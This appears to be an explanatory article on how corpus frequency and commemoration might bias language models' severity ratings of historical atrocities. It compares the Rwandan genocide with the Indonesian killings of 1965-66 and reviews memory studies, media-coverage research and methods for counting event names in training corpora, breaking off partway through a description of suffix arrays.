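# How corpus frequency and commemoration shape language models' judgments of historical harm severity

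## What the question asks and how severity can be judged

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. People ask language models which of two atrocities was worse, or how grave one was on a scale of one to ten. Some atrocities have museums, anniversaries and a large literature, while others that are similar in size and well documented are rarely discussed. Since a model learns from what people have written, its ratings might follow the evidence about a harm or the amount of discussion, and we can't tell which from a single answer.

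Two mass killings show the difficulty of judging severity. From April to July 1994, hardliners in Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government organised the killing of the country's Tutsi minority, and soldiers, police, militias and ordinary citizens carried it out. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, estimates that 562,000 to 662,000 Tutsi died. In Indonesia in 1965-66, the army and allied civilian militias killed members and supporters of the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI), then a legal party. Cribb and Ford, in *The killings of 1965-66*, estimate that about half a million people died in little more than five months. The army also detained another million people without charge, according to the historian Geoffrey Robinson in a lecture reported by McInerny (2018).

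*Contested Counting* (McDoom, 2020) describes the Rwandan genocide as etched into the conscience of humanity. In the lecture, Robinson ranked the Indonesian killings among the least known of the twentieth century. If a model is asked which was worse and answers "Rwanda", there may be sound reasons for that answer, or its training text may simply have contained far more about Rwanda.

### Severity, documentation, commemoration and salience

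Severity is how grave a harm was, judged by its scale, nature, manner and lasting impact, regardless of how well known it is. Documentation is the amount and quality of the evidence about it in archives, court records and scholarship. Commemoration is the public acts and institutions that keep it in memory, such as memorials, anniversaries, museums and school curricula. Salience is how prominent the harm is in public discussion, regardless of its severity or documentation. The four often rise together, so they are easy to confuse, but in many historical cases one is high while another is low.

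A harm can be very severe but have little salience. In *The Problems of Genocide Need to be Taken Seriously*, Moses (2025) asks who today recalls the 40 million Chinese dead of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation, or talks about the millions whom Moses counts as victims of the US bombing of North Korea. The question is rhetorical, and Moses does not measure how often people mention either event, but on those figures both belong near the top of any list of harms ranked by number of victims.

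The Indonesian killings of 1965-1966 are well documented but little known. Melvin (2017), in *Mechanics of Mass Murder*, used records from the former intelligence agency's archives in Banda Aceh to show that the military leadership started the killings and ran them as a coordinated national campaign. Smithsonian Magazine's *Declassified Records Show U.S. Knew About, Supported 1965 Massacre in Indonesia* covers further records released by the US State Department. Yet Robinson (2017), in *Down to the Very Roots*, found that the broader literature on genocide had largely neglected the case. The evidence is strong on who directed the killings but weak on how many people died. Adam, in *How Indonesia's 1965-1966 anti-communist purge remade a nation and the world*, cites the historian Robert Cribb's estimate of 200,000 to 800,000 deaths.

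A widely commemorated death toll can also be uncertain. Museums and memorials have long repeated a figure of 800,000 dead for Rwanda, as the sociology site The Society Pages notes, but scholars still dispute it.

Salience can change while the severity of the harm stays the same. Moses recounts that in the early 1940s, American newspapers reported the Nazi treatment of Jews in small columns at the back. The Holocaust later became the model against which people measure other atrocities.

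### A standard of severity that does not rest on fame

Judging whether a model's ratings track fame requires some account of severity that leaves fame out. International criminal law has a usable one. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and its prosecutor cannot pursue every case. In September 2016 the prosecutor's office published a policy paper on how it chooses, with gravity as the predominant criterion. The office assesses gravity by four factors:

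- Scale: the number of direct and indirect victims, the extent of the damage, and its spread over place and time.
- Nature: what the acts were, for example killing, rape, persecution, crimes against children, or imposing conditions of life meant to destroy a group.
- Manner of commission: the means, the degree of planning, abuse of official power, particular cruelty, the vulnerability of the victims, and any discriminatory motive.
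- Impact: the terror that followed, the increased vulnerability of victims, and the social, economic and environmental damage to their communities.

The office's later draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes, reproduced in CADE's *ICC Office of the Prosecutor invites public input on draft policy*, lists the same four factors.

None of the four factors concerns how well known a crime is. The policy paper does let the office pursue lower-level perpetrators whose conduct was "particularly grave or notorious", but that rule concerns whom to charge. A larger limitation is that the office wrote the criteria to choose cases for trial, largely among crimes within one conflict, so using them to compare two countries three decades apart stretches their purpose. The factors also have no weights, so they identify what should count towards a severity rating but do not produce a number. Ambos's *Introductory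 Note to Office of the Prosecutor* called the policy paper an important step forward, but added that abstract criteria cannot precisely determine the final choice, which remains at the prosecutor's discretion.

These criteria reveal differences between the two killings that the similar death tolls hide. On manner, both were organised from above. Robinson shows this for Indonesia by comparing regions. In West Java the commander, though firmly anticommunist, preferred mass arrests, and relatively few people died. In Bali the killing began only after the army had sidelined a commander loyal to President Sukarno, and about 80,000 people died in a little over three months. Decapitation, the display of corpses and sexual violence recurred across the country, and in a lecture Robinson attributed that uniformity to the army as well. On impact, the killings in Indonesia destroyed what was then the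 world's largest communist party outside government and brought General Suharto to power.

### Why a death toll is not enough

The obvious shortcut is to count the dead and rank by the total. It fails partly because the totals are so uncertain, even for an atrocity as closely studied as Rwanda's. Scholars cannot count the Tutsi dead directly with any confidence, so they subtract:

Tutsi deaths = (Tutsi population in 1991 × growth to July 1994) − Tutsi survivors

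Verpoorten begins with the 1991 census, which recorded about 597,500 Tutsi. Growth of 2.5 per cent a year brings that to 643,000 by the end of July 1994, and subtracting 150,000 survivors leaves 493,000 dead. But many Tutsi had reason to register as Hutu, to escape discrimination in schools and jobs. Local officials, who knew the families on their registers, recorded a Tutsi share of 10.63 per cent in 1987, compared with 8.42 per cent in the census. Using the higher share raises the estimated 1994 Tutsi population to about 812,000. With 150,000 to 250,000 survivors, the toll becomes 562,000 to 662,000. If the survivor count stays at 150,000, changing the population source adds 169,000 deaths to the estimate.

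McDoom, who also relied on local records, arrived at 491,000 to 522,000, a range that does not overlap with Verpoorten's. Outside the scholarly literature, claims range from 200,000 in a BBC documentary to more than a million in the Rwandan government's count. McDoom attributes the spread partly to politics, because the number and identity of the dead affect whether people see a genocide, a civil war or something in between, and who is recognized as a victim. Estimates also depend on which deaths are counted. McDoom counts only Tutsi who died inside Rwanda between 6 April and 19 July 1994. Verpoorten offers a "guestimate" of 542,000, with a very wide margin of error, for Hutu deaths across the whole decade, including deaths from disease in refugee camps. Whether those deaths belong to the same event is a historical judgment.

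Even if everyone agreed that half a million people died in each country, the two harms would still differ in ways that many people think matter. Verpoorten's figures imply that the killers in Rwanda murdered between 69 and 82 per cent of the country's Tutsi. The PKI had about 3.5 million members, so even if every Indonesian victim had belonged to the party, the killers would have murdered about one member in seven. But the harm in Indonesia also included the detention of a million people, whom a death toll doesn't count.

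### Why scholars disagree about ranking atrocities

People disagree about how much those differences should count. *Can We Compare Evils?* (Ratner, 2007) sets out the rival positions on whether genocide is worse than crimes against humanity, the wider legal category for large-scale attacks on civilians. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so the definition does not cover political groups.

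According to Ratner, most human rights scholars and practitioners hold that the two crimes are equally bad. Their view rests on the idea that every person has equal dignity, so it makes no moral difference whether the killers chose their victims as Tutsi or as communists. Others think genocide is worse because it attacks people for a trait they cannot change, or because groups have a value beyond that of their members. Some who rank genocide as worse would extend protection to any stable and permanent group. The philosopher David Luban thinks genocide should be worse but no longer is, because the Convention and the courts have stretched its definition until it barely differs from other mass killing. He would widen the definition to include the extermination of any civilian population.

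Ratner is drawn to the public's view that genocide stands apart, but also sees that treating the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia as a lesser matter demeans the people who died in them. An essay in the United Nations' magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2024), rejects the hierarchy outright. Its author works with survivor groups and says their most urgent worry is that the world will count their suffering as less important unless it is called genocide.

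This dispute affects how to interpret the ratings of the two killings, because a model could rate Rwanda above Indonesia on the view that genocide is worse, regardless of fame. Melvin argues that the Indonesian killings were genocide too, which would narrow the gap. But the legal category may itself depend on fame. Moses argues that the states negotiating the Convention modelled genocide on the Holocaust so that it would not cover their own colonial wars, expulsions and repression of political opponents. If he is right, treating genocide as worse already favours harms that resemble the Holocaust, the most famous one. A fair comparison therefore has to match events on intent and legal category as well as on numbers. Otherwise, a critic can always attribute the gap to a moral view.

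Another response is to refuse to rank. A contributor to ICC Forum's *The Gravity Question* points out that the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, does not define gravity, and attributes this to an understandable reluctance to rank extreme suffering. The prosecutor has had to rank cases anyway. A model can decline, and that may often be the better answer, but if it gives a number, it makes sense to ask what influenced it.

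### The salience effect

The salience effect is the part of a severity rating that changes with salience when severity and documentation stay fixed. As a difference:

Salience effect = E(rating | high salience, severity *s*, documentation *d*) − E(rating | low salience, severity *s*, documentation *d*)

E is the expected rating, the average a model would give if asked the same question many times; a single answer can vary by chance. The vertical bar means "given". If two harms are equal in severity and documentation, and the famous one has an average rating of 8.9 and the obscure one 8.1, the effect is 0.8 points. An effect of zero would mean that fame made no difference, and a negative effect would mean that the model rated famous harms lower. The raw gap between a model's ratings for Rwanda and Indonesia is not a salience effect, because the two killings differ in much more than fame. Documentation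 has to stay fixed because thin evidence is a legitimate reason for a cautious score.

The measure is a difference, so it is unaffected by any error that applies equally to all harms. Models have been found both to understate and to overstate severity. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found that models writing about contested history erred mostly by omission and euphemism, which understate severity; 54.5 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's responses did this. *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested scored the severity of historical oppression too high more often than too low, compared with human annotators. Neither result bears on the salience effect unless the size of the error differs between obscure and famous harms. No published study appears to have measured the salience effect for historical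 atrocities.

### How training text could reach a rating

Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of text, called the corpus. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely, so an event that appears in many documents shapes those numbers far more often than one that appears in a few. In post-training, developers then train the model on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better, which shapes its tone and how it handles sensitive subjects. For instance, a developer might train a model to add caveats before it compares atrocities.

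Corpus frequency is how often an event appears in the pretraining text under all its names. "Rwandan genocide" and "genocide against the Tutsi" both count. A text that repeats the Indonesian army's version of 1965 also counts, because frequency includes every mention, accurate or not. Researchers often have to use rougher measures. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) sampled 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in each of five languages and scored each prompt by the frequency of its rarest content word, as a proxy for how much a model had likely learned about the topic. The proxy is reasonable, but a prompt about an obscure massacre could consist entirely of common words and still score high.

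Frequency could affect a severity rating by changing how much information the model has about an event. If the corpus contains little about the event, the model may lack the death toll, the methods or the aftermath, and give a low score because the worst facts are missing. Putting those facts in the prompt would be the remedy in this case.

The model might instead have the facts but still compare the items wrongly. It may pick the better-known item as the larger, graver or correct one, a shortcut known as the popularity heuristic. More facts would not necessarily fix this.

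The last route is the rating scale itself. To rate a harm as a seven or a nine, a model needs some sense of what those numbers mean, and the atrocities that people most often call the worst in history may set the top of the range. The points of comparison also depend on how the question is asked. In separate rating, each event gets its own prompt, and the model has to supply its own comparisons. In joint rating, several events share one prompt, so the model can compare them directly, which also gives the popularity heuristic more opportunity to affect the ratings.

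## Why some harms are remembered and written about more than others

Most people learn about atrocities from schools, films, news reports and relatives, which mention some far more often than others. Scholars use the term collective memory for a group's shared understanding of its past, including events that no living member witnessed. How much people later write about a harm depends partly on its scale, but also on circumstances that have little to do with scale, such as who governed afterwards and whether survivors could speak.

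### How groups keep a past in view

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued in the 1920s that people remember as members of groups. A family, church or nation gives its members the dates, places and stories they use to organize their own memories. Halbwachs called these social frameworks. If the group scatters or stops talking about an event, its members lose the prompts that reminded them of it. A massacre that destroys a community therefore also removes many of the people who would have kept talking about it.

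National frameworks also limit what people learn about other countries. *Lost in translation?* examines online reviews of a Czech novel, Jáchym Topol's *The Devil's Workshop*, which draws on the mass killings in Belarus during the Second World War. Czech reviewers knew about Terezín and Auschwitz but had heard little about Belarus until they read the novel. A few reviews can't show what Czechs in general know, but even these readers, who were interested in the subject, had missed a very large part of it.

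The historian Pierre Nora used the term "sites of memory" for things that keep a past in view, including monuments, museums, anniversaries, flags and textbooks. Nora thought modern societies create them because the living traditions that once carried memory have weakened. These sites give people a recurring reason to gather and publish. An anniversary, for example, brings new speeches and articles every year, even if historians have found nothing new.

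Aleida Assmann, a German scholar of cultural memory, distinguished the canon from the archive. The canon is the small part of the past that a society keeps teaching, exhibiting and retelling. The archive is the much larger store that it preserves but rarely uses. The Indonesian intelligence records that Melvin used belonged to the archive in this sense for decades, because they survived but almost nobody knew what they contained.

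Attention also fades with time, usually in two stages. Songs, films, scientific papers and athletes' biographies lose attention quickly while it depends on people talking about them, then slowly once it depends mostly on records. A simple model captures this. Let *u* be the attention that comes from talk and *v* the attention that comes from records:

du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

In this model, talk about an event fades at rate *p* and turns into records at rate *r*, while attention to those records fades at a slower rate *q*. Total attention, the sum of talk (*u*) and attention to records (*v*), falls steeply and then settles into a long tail. If *r* is zero, there is no tail because no records are created. The model fits data on cultural products, but those data include no atrocities, and its smooth curve cannot represent a trial or film reviving interest decades later. It does show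 why the years just after an event matter so much, since that is when there is the most talk to turn into records.

### Where silences enter

In *Silencing the Past*, Trouillot (1995) identified four moments when silences enter history. People make sources by recording some things and not others. They make archives by choosing which records to keep. They make narratives by retrieving some of those records and building a story from them. Finally, they decide which stories matter, a step Trouillot called retrospective significance.

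Different silences in the historical record need different remedies. Trouillot describes a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and whom historians later forgot. Enough evidence survived for Trouillot to tell the colonel's story by rearranging it. The wider neglect of the revolution was harder to repair. Trouillot argues that the revolution was unthinkable to people at the time, so they treated it as insignificant even in the original sources, and adding facts would not have been enough.

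Factual accuracy doesn't settle how significant an event is. When Disney planned a park about American history, it hired historians as consultants. Trouillot accepted that the exhibits could have been as accurate as the average history book, but he still thought the empirical details were not the main issue. Similarly, every sentence in a collection of writings about atrocities could be true while the collection gave one event a thousand times the space of another.

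### How the Holocaust became a moral reference point

The sociologist Jeffrey Alexander has given the best-known explanation of how an atrocity gains significance in retrospect. The process starts with "carrier groups", people with the interest, position and skill to make a public claim about a terrible injury. They have to persuade a wider audience about what happened, who the victims were, why the audience should identify with them, and who was responsible. If they succeed, museums, rituals and school lessons preserve their account.

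In 1945, much of the Western public saw the camps as one set of wartime atrocities among others. Alexander describes the early story as one of progress, in which the Allies had defeated Nazism and the world could move on. A tragic version gradually replaced it. The diary of Anne Frank, the trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961 and the American television series *Holocaust* in 1978 brought audiences close to individual victims. The Holocaust came to stand for evil in general, and people used it to judge other wrongs. Power also mattered, because winning the war allowed the Allies to show the world what they had found. Alexander's account is about recognition and does not imply that the Holocaust was less grave than people now think.

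The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Genocide and Memory*, an article that grew out of a student paper, applies the same theory to the Holodomor, the famine of 1932-33 in Soviet Ukraine. By the article's figures, as many as 3.9 million Ukrainians starved. The Soviet state denied the famine, the victims were mostly peasants without well-connected relatives abroad, and Ukraine had no museum about it until recently. But politics can't fully explain why the Holodomor is less recognized than the Holocaust, because the evidence also differs. Nazi speeches and orders document an intent to destroy the Jews, while historians have no equally explicit record of intent for the famine.

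The literary scholar Michael Rothberg thinks that famous atrocities don't crowd out the memory of others, because memories don't compete for a fixed amount of space and people often use one history to describe another. The Black American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois saw the ruins of the Warsaw ghetto in 1949 and later wrote that the visit had changed how he understood racism in the United States. Ukrainian emigrants similarly called the famine the "Ukrainian Holocaust" and modelled their campaign for recognition on Holocaust remembrance. The campaign made the famine better known, but it also made the public figures less reliable. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes that some campaigners went on to claim 7 to 10 million deaths, well above the demographic estimate.

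Whether Rothberg is right probably depends on the medium. A library can add books about Ukraine without removing any about Auschwitz, but a half-hour news programme has to cut one story to fit in another.

### Rwanda and Indonesia

Rwanda and Indonesia differ at each of the moments that Trouillot described, mainly because of who held power after the killings. In Rwanda, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mostly Tutsi rebel army, defeated the government that had organised the genocide. The RPF has ruled ever since and has had strong reason to publicise the crime. In Indonesia, Suharto, the general whose army directed the killings, ruled until 1998, so his government had strong reason to hide them. Foreign governments had little incentive to intervene in the Indonesian case, since the United States and its allies had welcomed the destruction of the PKI.

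The difference in how much was written began with the sources. In Rwanda, the killers left bodies in churches and on roads, where survivors, peacekeepers and some foreign reporters saw them. In Indonesia, the army closed the left-wing press in early October 1965 and imprisoned many of the most likely witnesses for years. President Sukarno sent out a fact-finding commission that December, but it worked under army surveillance and reported about 80,000 deaths nationwide. Robinson gives roughly the same number for Bali alone.

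Trials then widened the gap, because each one produced testimony, judgments and news reports. In November 1994, the United Nations Security Council created a tribunal for Rwanda. The tribunal indicted 93 people and in 1998 delivered the first conviction for genocide by an international court. Inside Rwanda, community courts called gacaca handled close to two million cases by 2012. Indonesia's special military courts tried communist leaders and some of Sukarno's ministers, but no Indonesian court has tried anyone for the mass killings. The national human rights commission concluded in 2012 that crimes against humanity had taken place, but the attorney general did not prosecute. In 2015, activists held a people's tribunal in The Hague, but it had no legal force.

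Rwanda begins a period of mourning for the victims of its genocide on 7 April each year, and the United Nations marks the same date. In Jakarta, the main monument to the events of 1965 instead honours seven army officers whom a group of soldiers murdered at the start of October. The army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI) for those murders and used them to justify the mass killings that followed. Indonesians have therefore heard about 1965 every year, in a version that presents the communists as the killers. How often they mention 1965 would be a poor measure of how well they remember the half million dead.

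Film and school followed the same pattern. Suharto's government produced a long film about the officers' murder, which state television broadcast every year until the regime fell. Schools made pupils watch it and taught the same story from textbooks. A new curriculum in 2004 stopped naming the PKI as the culprit, but in 2007 the attorney general banned the books that followed it, and officials burned copies. Rwanda suspended history teaching for years after the genocide and later added the genocide to the curriculum. Abroad, millions of people learned about it from *Hotel Rwanda* (2004). The best-known film about the Indonesian killings, *The Act of Killing*, appeared in 2012, 47 years after they began, and its credits list many of the Indonesian crew as "Anonymous".

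Survivors had unequal chances to organise. Rwandan survivors' groups formed an umbrella organisation, Ibuka ("remember" in Kinyarwanda), in 1995. Indonesian survivors could not form an open national organisation until Suharto left power. They founded one in 1999, when anyone who had been an adult during the killings was over fifty. President Joko Widodo expressed regret for the killings only in 2023.

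The records are also in different languages. The Rwanda tribunal worked in English and French, and Human Rights Watch published its long investigation in both. The Indonesian army's files are in Indonesian, and many witnesses told their stories in Javanese, Balinese or other regional languages. Much of the early English record on Indonesia came from foreign embassies, so it covers what diplomats knew and cared about.

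Governments that commemorate past violence may still restrict what people can say about it. Rwanda's laws against "genocide ideology" make it risky to discuss killings of Hutu by the RPF, and Indonesia still bans communism under a 1966 decree. *Collective Trauma and the Social Construction of Meaning* describes a Polish bill that made it illegal to accuse the Polish people or state of complicity in the Holocaust. The bill followed public debate over evidence that some Poles had murdered their Jewish neighbours without Nazi coercion.

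As a result, the two cases differ in documentation as well as salience. Rwanda has testimony from courts across the country and many exhumed graves. Indonesia has had few exhumations. In 2000, survivors dug up a mass grave near Wonosobo in Central Java, and the next year a crowd prevented the reburial. The politics that kept the killings out of public discussion also kept investigators away from the graves. This makes it hard to find real cases that differ in salience but are equally well documented.

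### How closely news coverage follows the number of victims

In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India. On the same day a student wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting extensively and did not cover the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. The American government gave aid to victims of the earlier storm but not the later one.

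Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a general pattern, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered only about a tenth of them. Simply comparing covered and ignored disasters would be misleading, because worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid. So the economists looked for influences on coverage that were unrelated to a foreign disaster's severity. They used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories. Neither had a significant relationship with the number of people killed or affected.

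Busy news days did crowd out disasters. An extra 2.4 minutes on the top stories lowered the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and the chance of aid by 3. Eisensee and Strömberg also worked out how many more deaths a disaster needs on the busiest news days to have the same chance of aid as one on the quietest:

deaths (busiest) / deaths (quietest) = exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

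News pressure ranges from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. Each extra minute lowers the probability of aid by 0.0078, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of deaths raises it by 0.0442. A disaster at the highest news pressure would therefore need nearly six times as many deaths as one at the lowest to have the same probability of aid.

The kind of disaster and its location mattered even more. The networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage must kill 38,920 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one, and that an African disaster must kill about 45 times as many people as a European one. These ratios are so large because a tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage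 points. The bias is large, but the exact figures are unreliable because they come from extending a fitted curve, not from comparing matching pairs of disasters.

Some of the evidence also supports Rothberg. The networks were about 7 per cent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. Covering one story can therefore make coverage of a similar one more likely, even in a programme of fixed length.

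More recent data suggest that press coverage tracks severity somewhat better. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage still favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, but reporting on disasters abroad was strongly related to the number of deaths. Scale and newsworthiness both influence what journalists write, so the amount of coverage is a poor but not useless measure of severity.

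These studies mostly concern disasters without a perpetrator. Wars raise other problems, because readers and editors may identify with one side. In *Media Coverage of War Victims*, AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025) analysed more than 14,000 articles from the year after 7 October 2023. On that day, an attack led by Hamas killed over 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel then went to war in Gaza. By the end of the year studied, about 20 Palestinians had been killed or injured for every Israeli. The BBC, CNN and the *New York Times* published roughly equal numbers of stories about Palestinian and Israeli casualties. Al Jazeera English published about eight stories about Palestinian casualties for each one about Israeli casualties, which was also below the casualty ratio.

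A strictly proportional count is a crude standard, as the researchers acknowledge. A single day of mass killing attracts more attention than the same number of deaths spread over months, and journalists returned to 7 October as the start of the war. The *New York Times* also ran one story about an individual Israeli civilian for every six references to Israelis as a group, while the ratio for Palestinians was one to twelve. AlShebli and colleagues also found that Western outlets cast doubt on Palestinian casualty figures more often than on Israeli ones. Readers could therefore come away with a more vivid and more certain picture of one harm even if both received equal space.

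### National memories of one war

News coverage shapes what people hear at the time. Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *Competing national memories of World War II*, studied what people remember of the war after seven decades of schooling, films and family stories. They surveyed 1,338 people in eight Allied and three Axis countries. They asked people in the Allied countries what percentage of the victory their own country was responsible for, and the eight national averages added up to 309 per cent. On average, Russians claimed 75 per cent, Americans 54 and Britons 51.

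Ignorance of basic facts does not explain the bias well, since people in most of the countries scored about 90 per cent on a general knowledge test about the war. When participants had to divide 100 per cent among eight named Allies and "other countries", the average claim for their own country fell from about 40 per cent to 25. Seeing the alternatives reduced the bias, though requiring the answers to sum to 100 must have helped too. Even then, the eight countries' claims for themselves totalled 191 per cent.

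Self-flattery accounts for some of this, but it can't explain how people rated countries other than their own. Participants from other countries gave the United States 27 per cent of the credit and the Soviet Union 20. Yet about 1.1 million Soviet soldiers died in the Battle of Stalingrad alone, compared with 416,800 American soldiers in the whole war. Military deaths are only a rough proxy for a country's contribution, because they leave out things like American supplies, which mattered a great deal to the other Allies. Roediger and colleagues suspect that American films, novels and television have made the western front and the Pacific better known than the eastern front, but their study didn't test this.

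The survey was in English and named an American university, which might have favoured the United States. The researchers therefore repeated it on paper in German, Italian and Japanese, and the ratings of the Allied countries changed by less than two percentage points on average. They did not repeat it in Russian, Chinese or French. The participants were volunteers whom the researchers reached mainly through their own contacts, so the percentages may not represent whole populations.

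### What uneven coverage does to people's judgments

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is one reason coverage might distort judgment. In one experiment, participants heard a list of names containing 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. The less famous names were harder to remember, and 80 of the 99 participants who compared the two groups wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

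In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, pairs drawn from 41 causes of death and asked which killed more people in the United States. Participants generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only about a fifth of participants in each group chose strokes.

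In another experiment, people estimated the number of deaths from each cause directly. They overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Compared with their estimates for other causes of similar frequency, their estimates were also too high for homicide, tornadoes and floods, and too low for diabetes and asthma.

To find the source of the second error, the researchers read six months of a local newspaper in Oregon. It never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes of death, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 278 homicide deaths and 29 suicides, although suicide was more common. The frequency of newspaper coverage correlated with the second error at 0.56 to 0.59, more strongly than any other single measure they tried. In 1979, two of the researchers, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, reported a similar bias in an East Coast newspaper.

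This does not prove that the newspapers caused the errors. Editors may print what readers already find striking, so the same interest could shape both the coverage and the estimates. People's estimates also correlated much more strongly with the true death rates (about 0.9) than newspaper coverage did (0.33). Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that the higher figure overstates their participants' accuracy, because the death rates spanned a range of almost a million to one and the correlation could be high despite large errors. Still, people knew much more about causes of death than they could have learned from how often newspapers reported them.

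Later psychologists have questioned how much availability explains. Tversky and Kahneman had also asked whether certain letters appear more often in the first or third position of words, and most people wrongly chose the first. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters and found that estimates followed the real frequencies but were closer to the average. In their view, people keep a rough count and guess closer to the average when they are unsure. That would explain, without reference to the media, why people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. It explains less well why they overestimated homicide compared with diseases that killed about as many people.

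These experiments also tell us only a limited amount about how people judge the severity of atrocities, because participants estimated how many people die, which is only one part of severity, and people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Availability could make someone think a famous massacre killed more people than an obscure one. It may also make the famous massacre's worst details easier to recall, but none of these studies tested that.

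Knowing about the bias did not help much. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the likely sources of error to a new group of students and told them not to let publicity or memorable cases influence their answers. The students did no better than a control group. In a second attempt, the researchers showed participants badly wrong answers from earlier and asked them to improve on them. Participants who received the explanation came closer to the truth 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for those who did not.

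## How public memory becomes counts in training text

Lichtenstein and colleagues used a local newspaper as a rough guide to what people had read. With some language models, researchers can search the training text itself. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its OLMo models and their training text. That text comes from the Dolma corpus, which had three trillion tokens when *Dolma* (2024) introduced it and has since grown. Most developers keep their training text private, so what researchers know about corpus frequency comes from a handful of open corpora.

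To measure an event's frequency in a corpus, a researcher lists the event's names, discards the ambiguous ones, counts the rest, removes double counts and takes the logarithm of the total. For atrocities, most of the difficulty comes from the names.

### Listing an event's names

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines frequency as a cue in factual comparisons. It counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of an OLMo model, combining variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". Countries are relatively easy to count because people mostly agree on what to call them.

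In 2003 the UN General Assembly created a day of reflection on the "1994 Genocide in Rwanda". On 26 January 2018 it changed the wording to "1994 Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda", as recorded in its *International Day of Reflection on the 1994 Genocide against the Tutsi* (2018). The American and European Union delegates had reservations because the killers had also murdered Hutu and others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Designates 7 April International Day of Reflection on 1994 Genocide*. The new title does not contain the phrase "genocide in Rwanda", so a researcher who counted only that phrase could conclude that interest had fallen after 2018 when only the wording had changed.

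The Indonesian killings have no agreed name at all. Works on the subject write of "the killings of 1965-66", a "1965 Massacre in Indonesia" or an "anti-communist purge", and a search for one of these phrases misses the others. These are some of the candidates for each event:

| Name | Language | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rwandan genocide | English | Few false matches, but misses other wordings |
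| genocide against the Tutsi | English | Can overlap with other names in the same phrase |
| génocide des Tutsi | French | Some writers add an "s" or drop the accent |
| Jenoside yakorewe Abatutsi | Kinyarwanda | Probably rare in mostly English corpora |
| Kwibuka | Kinyarwanda | Also an ordinary verb |
| Indonesian mass killings of 1965–66 | English | A description with many variants |
| Indonesian genocide | English | Can also refer to East Timor |
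| Tragedi 1965 | Indonesian | Can cover the officers' murder, the mass killings or both |
| G30S/PKI | Indonesian | Refers to the officers' murder and blames the communists |

Kwibuka, the official term for Rwanda's genocide commemoration, means "to remember", as Francis explains in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*. The word almost certainly refers to the genocide when it appears in an English text, but in a Kinyarwanda text it could refer to remembering anything.

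The term G30S/PKI is harder to deal with. It combines an abbreviation of "30 September Movement", the group that murdered the army officers, with the initials of the communist party. Including it counts every repetition of the Suharto government's story as a mention of the mass killings, but excluding it misses the Indonesian texts that discuss the killings under that name.

Commemoration tends to give an event a fixed name, which makes text about it easier to find by searching. A simple count will therefore probably exaggerate how much more text there is about Rwanda than about Indonesia.

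Names also affect what a model can recall. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but labelled Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, an actor. In 23.7 per cent of pairs in a preliminary test, switching from the usual name to an alternative changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly.

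Nishida and colleagues also compared how often a person or thing appeared under all its names with how often the one name in the question appeared. When the question used the title of the Wikipedia article, the total still predicted accuracy after they controlled for the count of that name, although the partial correlations were only about 0.10 to 0.20. The count of that name added almost nothing. When the question used an alternative name, both counts usually helped predict accuracy. So it makes sense to add up the counts for all the names, but researchers should also keep the separate counts and use the same names in their prompts. The study covered only English.

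### Counting in an indexed corpus

Reading a whole corpus for each query is slow. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, needed 20 hours to search Dolma for 100 entities with grep, a standard text-search program, but only 20 minutes with an index.

The best-known index for this purpose is infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built on a structure called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The toy text "aabaca" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are:

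a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca

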